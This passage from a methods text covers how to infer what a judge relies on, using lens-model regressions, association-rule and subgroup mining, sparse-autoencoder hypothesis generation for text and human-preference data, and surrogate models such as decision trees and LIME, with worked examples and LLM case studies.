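The regression behind R_s matters most for finding out what a judge relies on, but "consistency" is a misleading name for R_s. R_s is low if the judge wavers or follows a fixed rule that is not a weighted sum. The user in the running example never wavers but has an R_s of only 0.88 (the square root of 0.78). Repeating cases is the only way to tell these two causes of a low R_s apart.

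Karelaia and Hogarth found that models of judges would reach an average accuracy of 0.64, against 0.55 for the judges themselves. Matching was worse in tasks with more than three cues (0.71) than in simpler ones (0.88). These results come mostly from laboratory tasks, and 62% of the laboratory studies used uncorrelated cues, while none of the field studies did. Few papers reported data on individual judges, so the analysis had to use averages. Karelaia and Hogarth also point out that one set of weights per person cannot represent someone who relies on different cues in different cases.

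The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks and has a published correction, so its averages may differ slightly. In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013), Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann objected that earlier reviews had not corrected for problems such as measurement error. When they corrected for these problems in 31 studies, the values in the equation rose and models of judges looked more successful.

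### A court, a bank and language models

The comparison of LLMs with the European Court of Human Rights, described earlier, is the present-day version of this method. Weller and Barkett used logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes/no decision. They added a ridge penalty, which keeps the weights small. Without a penalty, logistic regression has no finite solution when the cues separate the decisions perfectly, as in the six images. The penalty also spreads weight over correlated cues, so a cue the court ignored can get some weight because it accompanies one that mattered.

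GPT-5.4-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 all had a cosine above 0.82 with the court. Mistral Large, DeepSeek-v3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano had cosines close to zero or negative. Neither price nor general benchmark scores predicted how close an LLM was to the court. LLMs that weighted the cues more like the court also predicted its decisions more accurately, with a correlation of 0.85. This correlation is less certain than it looks, because its 30 data points come from only ten LLMs, each tested with three kinds of prompt.

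One kind of prompt described the court's weights to the LLM, calling each cue a strong, moderate or weak indicator. This raised the cosine by 0.91 for GPT-5.4-nano and by 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5, while the best models had little room to improve. Another kind of prompt told each LLM how its own weights differed from the court's and asked it to correct itself. This raised the cosine by 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but lowered it by 0.35 for Grok 4.1 Fast, which had started near the top.

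There are two reasons to be cautious about the court's weights. First, the regression on the 45 cues ranked a case with a violation above a case without one only 71% of the time, so the weights describe just part of what the court does. Second, GPT-5.4-mini coded the cues and also came first in the ranking. Its coding may have favoured its own way of reading a case, although Grok 4.1 Fast did almost as well and took no part in the coding.

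The second study used 1,000 old credit decisions from Germany, described by 20 attributes of the loan and the applicant. Weller and Barkett compared five LLMs with the bank on 600 of them, half good risks and half bad. The cosines ranged from −0.25 to 0.06, and the LLMs agreed with the bank in 44–54% of cases, which is about chance level. But regressions on the attributes predicted each LLM's decisions very well, so the LLMs had stable policies that differed from the bank's. They also differed from each other. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini 68%, with similar accuracy. DeepSeek's weights are less reliable because they depend on about 33 approvals. Cosine and accuracy correlated at 0.77 here, but this fell to 0.36 without GPT-5.4-nano. Plotting the points helps reveal when a correlation depends this heavily on one model.

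Weller and Barkett also measured how much of each list of weights fell on attributes that anti-discrimination law now protects. For the bank, the share was 0.16 for marital status and sex and 0.13 for being a foreign worker, about as much as for housing or length of employment. The LLMs' initial shares averaged 0.08 and 0.11. When the prompt described the bank's weights, the LLMs' weights moved towards the bank's on ordinary risk factors, for example from 0.18 to 0.35 on the state of the applicant's current account, but not on the protected attributes. The share for foreign workers fell in four of the five LLMs, in Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0.15 to 0.03. Part of this fall occurs because the weights are scaled to a fixed total length, so some must shrink when others grow, but that can hardly explain so large a drop.

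The regressions showed that the LLMs used foreign-worker status less than the bank did, yet Claude labelled it as highly important in 57% of cases, so the LLMs' own accounts would have been misleading. Training against discrimination might explain the lower use. Weller and Barkett leave open whether the LLMs rejected attributes such as this one or are generally poor at adopting someone else's policy, and the credit task may have been too hard for them.

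### Using valid cues backwards

In the lens model equation, G can be negative, meaning that a judge treats signs of one answer as signs of the other. Laubrock found this in language models that judged whether short German chat messages came from a human or an AI. The analysis described 300 messages by 34 text properties, such as word length, readability and adjective frequency. After post-training, G on messages left out of the fitting was −0.49 for Gemma 3 4B, −0.58 for Gemma 3 12B and −0.61 for Qwen3 8B. These models tended to take long words, adjectives and nouns as signs of AI, but in this collection the human messages contained more long words and adjectives. In Gemma 3 12B, the correlation between word length and the answer "AI" rose from −0.04 before post-training to 0.24 after it. Qwen3 already used the cues in the wrong direction before post-training. OLMo 2 used them in the right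 direction after post-training, with a G of 0.37.

The 34 properties predicted authorship with a correlation of 0.56 on the messages used to fit the regression and 0.40 on messages left out of the fitting. The first figure was higher partly because, with so many properties and only 300 messages, the regression also fitted chance patterns.

A similar analysis of hotel reviews used 15 cues to study how models tell genuine reviews from fake ones. After post-training, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as genuine, although length and detail had almost no correlation (0.03) with whether a review was genuine. The models ignored the most useful cue, first-person pronouns, which were more common in the fakes. Laubrock notes that the lens analysis is correlational and that many of the text properties correlate with each other. The analysis shows which properties the answers correlate with,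 but not whether, for instance, long words themselves make a model answer "AI".

### What a weighted sum hides

A linear regression gives each feature the same effect in every input. For the six images, explosions add 0.33 whatever else is in the picture. Under the example rule, explosions make no difference to most images, but they decide the judgement if there is humour and no nudity. Multiplying features together can express this. Writing H, E and N for the three features, the example rule is exactly

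like = 1 − H + H × E − H × E × N

The weights of a plain sum also depend on which inputs are in the table. If the user judged all eight combinations by the example rule, the weights would be −0.25 for nudity, −0.75 for humour and 0.25 for explosions, all closer to zero than before. If the user instead disliked both unjudged images, the weight for nudity would be +0.25. The six judgements fit either case, so we cannot tell from them whether nudity lowers or raises the user's liking on average. The weight of −0.5 for nudity was correct for humorous images, but the regression also applied it to images without humour, where the table has nothing to compare.

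In the worst case, a weighted sum explains none of the variation in the judgements. Suppose a user likes images with either nudity or explosions but not both. Over all eight combinations, every correlation with "like", every weight and R² are zero.

More often the weighted sum fits well and the analyst wrongly concludes that the rule is simple. Goldberg describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge 180 combinations of size, shape and colour. The correct answers followed a rule in which the effect of one property depended on the others. These answers correlated 0.84 with one participant's judgements and 0.89 with a weighted sum fitted to those judgements. A weighted sum can therefore approximate a rule that is not a sum, even more closely than the judgements it was fitted to.

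People can also describe their own rules as more complicated than they are. One psychologist in Hoffman's paper said he judged sociability from patterns of scores, with some scores counting only in pairs and only at the extremes. An equation based on his description correlated 0.88 with his judgements, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. Hoffman warned against generalising from a single person, but an analyst should test a complicated rule against a simple one before believing it.

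Testing for combinations takes a lot of data. The 45 cues in the court study form 990 pairs, nearly as many as there were cases, not counting combinations of three. Non-linear surrogate models, such as decision trees, can search for combinations without a separate weight for every possible product.

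## Mining rules and other patterns from the judgements

A regression can include a combination of features only if the analyst adds a column for it. Pattern mining searches the combinations and returns those that tend to occur with a particular judgement, often as rules such as "if an image has nudity and humour, the user dislikes it". Such rules are easy to read, but even a modest list of features allows a huge number of them, and many will fit the judgements by chance.

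### Support, confidence and lift

An association rule X ⇒ Y links a set of conditions X to an outcome Y. To study an interpreter, Blandfort and colleagues keep only the rules whose conditions are input features and whose outcome is a judgement. A rule's support is the share of all cases in which both X and Y hold. Its confidence is the share of cases with X that also have Y, or P(Y | X). Its lift is the confidence divided by P(Y), so a lift above 1 means that Y is more common when X holds than it is overall.

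The user dislikes half of the six images. Four images contain humour and the user dislikes three of those, so "humour ⇒ dislike" has a confidence of 3/4 and a lift of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5.

| Rule | Images that meet the conditions | Support | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nudity ⇒ dislike | 4 | 2/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| humour ⇒ dislike | 4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| nudity and humour ⇒ dislike | 2 | 2/6 | 1 | 2 |
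| no humour ⇒ like | 2 | 2/6 | 1 | 2 |

The last two rules never fail, but each is based on only two images. If the three dislikes were assigned to the six images at random, both images with nudity and humour would be disliked a fifth of the time. The evidence for adding nudity to the humour rule is even weaker, because three of the four humorous images are disliked, and by chance these would include both images with nudity half of the time. The rule "no humour ⇒ like" is violated by three of the four functions that fit the six judgements, because both humourless images also contain nudity.

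A rule can also have high confidence when the relationship is negative. If a user likes 90% of all images and 80% of the humorous ones, "humour ⇒ like" has a confidence of 80%, although humour makes a like less probable. The rule's lift is 0.89, and a lift below 1 indicates a negative relationship. In *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, Hämäläinen and Webb (2017) report that the top 197,183,686 rules found by support and confidence in a standard benchmark dataset were all negative relationships.

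### How Apriori prunes the search

Checking every combination of conditions quickly becomes impossible. The Apriori algorithm avoids much of this work. When a set of conditions matches too few cases, it skips every larger set that contains it, because adding a condition can never increase the number of matches.

Suppose we want rules that end in "dislike" and match at least two of the six images. Apriori first counts single features among the dislikes and finds nudity in two, humour in three and explosions in one. Explosions appear in too few images, so the algorithm doesn't need to count "nudity and explosions", "humour and explosions" or all three features together. The only remaining pair, "nudity and humour", matches two images and passes. Apriori then calculates the confidence of the surviving rules. Agrawal and Srikant developed their algorithms for shop sales and found them three to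 more than ten times as fast as earlier ones (*Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules*, 1994).

A minimum support can exclude rules that are rare but reliable. If a user dislikes every picture of a spider, but only three pictures in a thousand show one, a minimum of ten cases excludes the rule. Hämäläinen and Webb point out that such rare patterns can be the most significant ones in the data.

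### Emerging patterns and subgroups

An emerging pattern is a set of conditions that is much more common in one group of cases than in another. Its growth rate is its frequency in the first group divided by its frequency in the second. Humour occurs in all three disliked images and in one of the three liked images, so its growth rate from likes to dislikes is 3. Nudity occurs in two of the three images in each group, so its growth rate is 1. Nudity and humour never occur together in the liked images, so the growth rate of "nudity and humour" is infinite, although only two images support it.

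The growth rate is useful for rare judgements. For example, an annotator might mark 20 of 1,000 posts as aggressive. Insults might appear in half of those 20 posts and in 5% of the other 980. The growth rate would then be 10, but the rule "insult ⇒ aggressive" would have a confidence of only 10/59, or 17%, so a search for high-confidence rules would discard it.

Subgroup discovery allows more kinds of conditions. Pellegrina and Vandin (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling*, define a subgroup by a set of conditions, each naming a category or a numeric range. "Answers of 300 to 500 words that contain a list" would be a subgroup for an LLM grader. They measure a subgroup's quality by the covariance of X and Y, P(X and Y) − P(X) × P(Y). This equals the subgroup's share of all cases multiplied by the difference between the rate of Y inside it and the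 overall rate. For "humour ⇒ dislike" it is 4/6 × (3/4 − 1/2) = 1/6. For "nudity and humour ⇒ dislike" it is 2/6 × (1 − 1/2), which is also 1/6. Lift is higher for the second rule, but their covariance is the same because the second covers half as many images. The outcome can also be a number, such as a grade, and then averages replace the rates.

### Counting the false alarms

With 50 yes/no features, there are 100 possible rules with one condition, because a rule can require each feature to be present or absent. There are 4,900 rules with two conditions (1,225 pairs of features, with four versions each) and 156,800 with three (19,600 triples, with eight versions each). In total, 161,800 rules with up to three conditions could end in "dislike". If the interpreter ignored all 50 features, we would expect about 8,000 of these rules to pass a test at the 5% level.

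False alarms also come in clusters. If "humour and outdoors" passes by luck, "humour, outdoors and no dog" probably will too, so a long list of similar rules may contain only one piece of evidence. *From Ideas to Actions* (2026), which mined 23,308 patterns from public data as advice for new ventures, warns readers not to treat overlapping patterns as independent findings. Of the 9,535 patterns that were significant before correction, 6,313 survived the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and only 327 survived the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

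The table below shows what different remedies require. It assumes a large collection of images, half of them disliked, and a rule that never fails. Such a rule would fit n images by chance with probability of about 0.5ⁿ.

| What the analyst tests | Threshold for the p-value | Images the rule must cover |
|---|---|---|
| one rule, chosen in advance | 0.05 | 5 |
| all rules with one condition | 0.0005 | 11 |
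| all rules with up to two conditions | 0.00001 | 17 |
| all rules with up to three conditions | 0.0000003 | 22 |
| 20 rules, on held-out images | 0.0025 | 9 of the held-out images |

Limiting the length of rules therefore makes real ones easier to detect, as long as the interpreter's own rule is short. *Layered Critical Values* (Webb, 2008) proposed a compromise that gives different parts of the search different thresholds. One version divides the 5% equally among the rule lengths and then among the rules of each length. In our example, a perfect rule would have to cover 13 images if it has one condition, 19 if it has two and 24 if it has three. Compared with a single threshold of 22, this makes short rules easier to confirm and the longest ones slightly harder.

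With testing on held-out cases, as described earlier, the size of the original search doesn't matter, because only the few rules chosen for testing count. But a rule about a rare feature may be lost if most cases with that feature fall in one part of the data.

The analyst can also leave out rules that cannot pass. With three dislikes among six images, "nudity and humour ⇒ dislike" cannot get a p-value below 0.2. Hämäläinen and Webb call such rules untestable. They need not count towards the correction because they cannot cause false alarms.

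The analyst can also shuffle the judgements among the cases, which breaks any real link with the features, and search again. After many shuffles, the analyst sets the threshold at the p-value that the best rule beats in only 5% of the shuffled tables. This method accounts for the overlap between rules and usually detects more real patterns than the Bonferroni correction, but it takes a lot of computing time because every shuffle needs a complete new search. Pellegrina and Vandin developed an algorithm that needs only a few resampled tables. Van Leeuwen and Ukkonen, in *Expect the Unexpected* (2016), note that subgroup discovery easily produces thousands or millions of patterns, so some such safeguard is essential.

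### Finding the features themselves

All these methods can only combine features that somebody has recorded. Blandfort and colleagues describe methods that look for characteristic patches in images to use as features. A recent approach for text extracts features from embeddings with a sparse autoencoder.

Individual numbers in an embedding are hard to name partly because each tends to mix several properties of the text. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, a joke adds (3, 1) to it, and a threat adds (1, 3). Jokes and threats both raise the first number, so we cannot tell from a high value which of them the text contains.

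An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a middle layer. In the version used here, an encoder turns the embedding e into a list z of M numbers, one for each unit of the middle layer, and a decoder turns z into a reconstruction ê:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc))

ê = W_dec z + b_dec

The network learns the weights W and the offsets b. TopK keeps the k largest numbers in the list and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The autoencoder is sparse because at most k units are active for any text. Training reduces the squared distance between e and ê.

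Each unit has its own list of numbers in W_dec, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activity. In the example, one unit could learn (3, 1) and another (1, 3). A text with a joke would then need only the first unit, while a text with both a joke and a threat, at (4, 4), would need both. Because few units can be active at a time, training favours units that each capture a pattern that recurs across many texts. Training doesn't require a unit to have a meaning that people can name, so this needs a separate check.

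### HypotheSAEs

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method based on this idea. The method takes texts and an outcome, such as restaurant reviews and their star ratings, and returns a chosen number of hypotheses in plain language.

1. Embed the texts and train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings, ignoring the outcome.
2. Select the units that predict the outcome, using a lasso regression. This adds a penalty for the total size of the weights, which makes many of them exactly zero. The method adjusts the penalty until the desired number of units is left, for example 20.
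3. Describe each unit. An LLM reads texts that activate the unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, and proposes a concept found in the first group but not the second. It makes several proposals.
4. Test the descriptions. A second LLM uses each proposal to label 100 strongly activating and 100 weakly activating texts, and the most accurate proposal wins.
5. Label fresh texts according to the winning descriptions, and regress the outcome on those labels.

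The regression in the last step tests the descriptions and not the units, which matters because a unit can predict the outcome well while its description does not. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much can be lost. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, where the outcome lies between 0 and 1. If Z stands for an active unit and Ẑ for a text that fits the description, then

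|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0))

Precision is how often the unit is active when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the unit is active. If both are 0.9, and the unit is active in 10% of texts and the description fits 10%, the limit is 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11. An S of 0.20 for the unit then means an S of at least 0.09 for the description. If precision and recall are both 0.8, the limit is 0.22, which is too large to guarantee that S is above zero for the description.

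Movva and colleagues generated 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets: clicks on news headlines, restaurant ratings, and the party membership of speakers in the US Congress. Of these 60 hypotheses, 45 were significant on new texts, compared with 20 to 24 for each of three other methods. One of those methods predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, but largely because hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience" restated the task.

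Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and headlines with a question for the reader got fewer. The website had shown its readers different headlines for the same article at random, so a difference in clicks reflects the headlines. But surprise may not have caused the extra clicks, because two headlines usually differ in several ways.

For the speeches, the method cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes. The slowest competing method, which uses an LLM to check its hypotheses against every training text, cost about $70 and took 15 hours, even though it used less than a fifth as many speeches.

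### What's in My Human Feedback?

Companies train LLMs partly on comparisons in which a person reads two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to find out what these choices depend on. They analysed seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems.

The first step is to subtract the embedding of answer B from that of answer A and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has 32 units, of which four are active on average. Adding more units mostly produced duplicates. Units can take negative values here, so the same unit can be positive when A contains more jokes than B and negative when it contains fewer.

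An LLM then describes each unit from five pairs that activate it strongly. Another LLM reads 300 other pairs and decides which answer fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep a description only if these decisions correlate significantly with the unit's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 units passed, compared with 12.7 when they replaced the autoencoder's units with individual numbers from the embedding.

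The method has not yet used anyone's choices. The descriptions show a dataset's measurable preferences, the ways its paired answers differ. If both answers in every pair are equally religious, for example, we cannot learn from the choices whether people prefer religious answers. This is the requirement that features vary, applied to pairs. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the two datasets have different measurable preferences. PRISM's answers came from 21 LLMs and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers came from one LLM, prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and differed more in content, such as whether they mentioned the environment.

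The final step finds the expressed preferences, meaning the features that predict which answer people chose. A logistic regression estimates the effect of each feature while holding the difference in length constant:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × length difference)

Here σ converts any number into a probability. On LMArena, where the public votes between two LLMs' answers, refusing the user's request lowered the predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. In the pairs with the most extreme values, the refusals were appropriate responses to toxic requests, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. Headings, lists and bold type raised the win rate by 19 points. Preferences also conflicted between datasets. Jokes helped an answer on LMArena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants.

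Movva and colleagues compared these features' predictions with those of a reward model, an LLM trained to predict people's choices, to see how much the features leave out. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over five datasets, the features reached 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On LMArena the features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but on HH-RLHF they achieved only 30%, so the descriptions miss most of what drives the choices in that dataset.

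Some people in Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred an answer. An LLM compared 5,000 of these explanations, which the method had not used, with the four active features of each pair of answers. At least one feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. However, people's explanations are an imperfect standard, as the survey of stated priorities in the first section showed.

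Movva and colleagues state that they cannot be sure the features cause people's choices. In Community Alignment, for example, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although three quarters of the participants called themselves centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. People may have been rejecting irrelevant answers, in which case the effect would disappear for prompts about the environment. A reward model can still learn to penalise the topic itself, because it can pick up features that don't cause people's choices.

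These effects are also averages over many people, so they do not describe any single interpreter. When Movva and colleagues let the feature weights in Community Alignment vary by person, people disagreed most about layout. Writing in paragraphs instead of lists was the least popular feature overall, yet an estimated 18% of people preferred it. Fitting a personal weight for this feature on up to 16 of a person's conversations raised the AUC for predicting their other choices by about 1%.

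### Asking a language model for the principles

Inverse Constitutional AI, by Findeis and colleagues (2025), has the same aim but does not use an autoencoder. It prompts an LLM with individual pairs and their preferred answers to generate principles that could explain each choice. It then clusters similar principles, has an LLM apply them to the data, and keeps those that fit best.

Movva and colleagues compared their autoencoder with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the top ten features from each on five datasets. Of the autoencoder's 50 features, 43 were significant predictors, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. In a joint regression, 34 and 21 were significant, so each method found something the other had missed. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce broad principles, such as answering the question with specifics, and missed LMArena voters' preference for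 unsafe answers. It did better than the autoencoder on one dataset about safety, where eight of its principles and four of the autoencoder's features were significant in the joint regression. The comparison comes from the autoencoder's developers, and the number of significant features is a weak measure of which list is more useful.

### Searching within groups of cases

A feature can predict an outcome for uninteresting reasons. In the congressional speeches, HypotheSAEs found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was one of the strongest signs of a Republican speaker, but the phrase is procedural and reveals nothing about policy. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, let the researcher name background variables, or covariates, and search for features that predict the outcome among cases with the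 same values of those variables.

They distinguish two problems. First, patterns in larger groups may hide a pattern in a small one. To prevent this, one method subtracts each group's averages from the features and the outcome, then gives cases from small groups more weight in the lasso regression. Second, an effect can change direction between groups. If our user disliked both unjudged images, nudity would make the user like humorous images less and humourless ones more, and the overall average would hide this. For such cases, the other method adds the product of each feature and covariate to the regression.

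Xu and colleagues tested both methods on summaries of bills, setting up the test so that they knew the correct hypotheses. They scored each proposed hypothesis from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched the correct one. When the relevant group was rare, reweighting scored 0.73 and the ordinary lasso 0.39. When effects changed direction, the products scored 0.60 and the lasso 0.48. Each method helped only with the problem it was designed for, so the researcher has to judge in advance which problem is likely.

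For real speeches and transcripts of maths lessons, experts rated how helpful they found the hypotheses that only one of the two methods had produced. The reweighting method averaged 3.10 out of 5 and the ordinary lasso 2.50, but these averages are based on five hypotheses from each method and two experts per subject. As with confounders in a regression, neither method can correct for a covariate that the researcher did not name.

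## Training a surrogate model to stand in for the interpreter

A surrogate model gives an answer for every case, whereas a mined rule covers only the cases that meet its conditions, and two good rules can give opposite answers for the same case. The analyst trains the surrogate to reproduce the interpreter's judgements and then studies it instead, because it can be run as often as needed and inspected directly. The findings describe the surrogate, and they also apply to the interpreter only if both rely on the same things, which good predictions do not guarantee.

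### Fitting the surrogate and measuring its fidelity

The analyst collects the interpreter's judgements, chooses a class of models, such as decision trees, and fits one to part of the data. The surrogate is trained to predict the interpreter's judgements, whether or not they are correct. If an annotator marks harmless jokes as aggressive, a good surrogate does too. The analyst measures the surrogate's fidelity on held-out cases before drawing any conclusions from it.

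A fidelity score is hard to interpret without a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score for always giving the most common judgement, and the ceiling depends on the interpreter's own consistency. Suppose an annotator marks 60% of posts as harmless, and repeated posts suggest a ceiling of 90%. A surrogate that agrees with the annotator on 84% of new posts covers 24 of the 30 points between floor and ceiling, or 80%. Overall agreement can hide failures on rare judgements. If the annotator marks only 3% of posts as aggressive, a surrogate that never marks a post as aggressive can still have a fidelity of 97%, so the analyst should also report the agreement on aggressive posts alone.

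Many surrogates output probabilities, which are commonly scored by negative log-likelihood. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gave to the interpreter's actual judgement, averaged over all cases. Lower scores are better. A perfect surrogate scores 0, and one that always gives two options equal probability scores 0.69.

### Classes of surrogate

| Model class | What the analyst can read | Where it fits poorly |
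|---|---|---|
| decision tree | a path of questions for each case | gradual trends, which need many splits |
| rule list | if–then rules, applied in order | rules with many exceptions |
| additive model | one curve per feature | effects that depend on other features |
| concept pipeline | the concepts detected and how they combine | anything missing from the list of concepts |
| neural network | very little directly | small datasets |

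The example rule can be written as a short rule list: if there is no humour, like; otherwise, if there is nudity, dislike; otherwise, if there are explosions, like; otherwise, dislike. Each rule applies only when the earlier ones have not, so long lists become hard to follow. An additive model adds up a separate curve for each feature. It can describe a grader who prefers essays of medium length, which a single weight for length cannot. But like a weighted sum, it needs an extra term for every combination of features that matters.

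A concept pipeline uses one model to detect named concepts and a simpler model to predict the interpreter's judgement from them. It suits images and text, where the raw input is hard to interpret. Blandfort and colleagues mention pipelines that predict sentiment from adjective–noun pairs detected in images, and one that uses a list of visual concepts to classify tweets by young people thought to be in gangs. The analyst can check each step separately, which matters because a "weapon" detector may also respond to dark scenes. The pipeline would then be using darkness but labelling it "weapon".

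It often helps to fit a readable model and a neural network to the same judgements. If they predict equally well, the readable model has probably not missed much that the data could reveal. If the neural network predicts better, the cases where it does so can suggest what to add to the readable model.

### Two trees for one user

Software usually grows a decision tree one question at a time, choosing the question that leaves the purest groups. A common measure of impurity is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of likes in a group. It is 0.5 for the six images together. Splitting on humour reduces the average impurity to 0.25, compared with 0.44 for explosions and 0.5 for nudity, so humour becomes the tree's first question.

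The user likes both humourless images, so that branch is finished. The other branch has four images, of which the user likes one, and an impurity of 0.375. Splitting it on explosions gives two disliked images without explosions, and one liked and one disliked image with them. Splitting it on nudity gives two disliked images with nudity, and one liked and one disliked image without it. Both splits reduce the impurity to 0.25, so the choice depends on something arbitrary, such as the order of the columns. The remaining feature then separates the last two images.

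A standard importance score adds up how much each feature reduces impurity, counting larger groups more heavily. The two finished trees give these shares:

| Feature | Tree that asks about explosions second | Tree that asks about nudity second |
|---|---|---|
| humour | 50% | 50% |
| explosions | 17% | 33% |
| nudity | 33% | 17% |

The last question gets a higher importance score than the one before it because it separates its two images perfectly. Ranking the two features by their position in the tree therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by importance score.

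Both trees compute the example rule, so they agree on all eight combinations. In that rule, explosions and the absence of nudity play the same part, because a humorous image needs both to be liked. We therefore can't learn anything about the user from either ranking. The trees also predict "like" for the two unjudged combinations, because the branch for humourless images tests no other features. At least one of these predictions would be wrong under each of the three rival functions.

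### LIME: a surrogate for the neighbourhood of one input

A simple model may describe an interpreter badly overall but well for inputs similar to a particular one. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, uses this idea to explain single judgements. It works only if the interpreter can be queried with new inputs.

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph.
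2. Record the interpreter's judgement of each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that decreases with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted judgements, allowing only a few features.

The weights in the linear model are the explanation. They depend on how quickly a copy's influence decreases with its distance from the original, and the analyst has to choose that rate. For example, we can explain why the user likes image 2 (011), assuming the example rule. With only three features, we can use all eight combinations as copies and multiply a copy's influence by the same factor for each feature that differs from the original.

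| Factor per changed feature | Nudity | Humour | Explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | −0.64 | −0.36 | 0.64 |
| 1/2 | −0.44 | −0.56 | 0.44 |
| 1 (all copies count equally) | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 |

If LIME is limited to two features, it picks explosions and nudity at a factor of 1/4. At a factor of 1/2, it picks humour and either explosions or nudity, which are tied. Each row correctly summarises a neighbourhood of a different size. The summary of the narrowest neighbourhood best explains why the user likes this image, because removing the humour alone would not change the judgement.

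An altered copy of a review with half its words missing is no longer ordinary English, and the interpreter may respond to the gaps. LIME usually draws its copies at random, so a second run can give a different explanation. Few people would judge hundreds of these copies, so an analyst might apply LIME to a surrogate of the person instead, but the explanation then approximates the surrogate, which itself only approximates the person.

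### Agreeing with the interpreter for other reasons

Suppose a user likes all images with explosions and no others. In 98% of images, smoke and explosions are either both present or both absent. A surrogate that detects only smoke then agrees with the user on 98% of held-out images, although the user doesn't care about smoke. Held-out images don't expose the mistake because smoke and explosions go together in them too.

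In 2018 Blandfort and colleagues knew of no extensive study of which properties carry over from an interpreter to a model trained on its judgements. As a clear example of one that doesn't, they noted that tiny pixel changes, which people would ignore, can alter the answers of image classifiers trained on people's labels. They considered simple surrogates safer in this respect, because a simple model cannot pick up complicated noise. However, even a decision tree with only one question can base its prediction on smoke.

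### Why refitting can change the ranking

Our two trees tied because of a coincidence in six images, but correlated features often cause similar problems in large datasets. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that a ranking of such features cannot always be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the fitted model gives the first more importance. A stable ranking stays the same when the analyst refits the model, for example with a different random seed. A complete ranking orders every pair, without ties.

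To prove this, suppose one fit gives explosions more importance than smoke and a second gives smoke more. A complete ranking must put one of them higher, say explosions. If the ranking is stable, it puts explosions higher for both fits, which is unfaithful to the second fit. Putting smoke higher would be unfaithful to the first. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

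The theorem applies only if refitting can reverse the order. This can happen with boosted trees, a popular model class that adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Once an early tree has used smoke, it has also captured most of what explosions could contribute, so later trees gain less from using explosions. Random choices during training determine which feature is used first. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48% of pairs of fits.

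Two correlated features are likely to swap places in the importance ranking only if they are also similarly important. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and always ranked higher.

Caraker and colleagues tested how common the problem is by fitting boosted trees 20 times to each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of correlated features appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the fits. This was true of 52 datasets (68%), including 40 of the 43 with at least 20 features. Since one unstable pair is enough to count, an unstable dataset's rankings may still be useful, but even a single pair can matter. In a simulation with 6,602 rejected loan applicants, 43% would have received a different main reason for the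 rejection from at least one of 25 equally valid fits.

The proposed remedy is to fit many models, average their importance scores and report a tie when the remaining difference is too small to trust. Averaging our two trees gives humour 50% and the other features 25% each, which is the right answer for the example rule. Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25 fits, but smaller differences in importance require more. Keeping the risk of a wrong order at 5% takes about 2.7 × (σ/Δ)² fits, where Δ is the average difference in importance and σ is its standard deviation across fits. For the two tumour measurements, this comes to about 120 fits. The method takes more computing time, leaves some pairs unranked and produces an average that no longer describes any single model.

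A tie also does not show that the interpreter gives two features equal weight. If smoke and explosions always occurred together, they would tie in the average even for a user who responded only to explosions.

### Centaur, a surrogate for people in experiments

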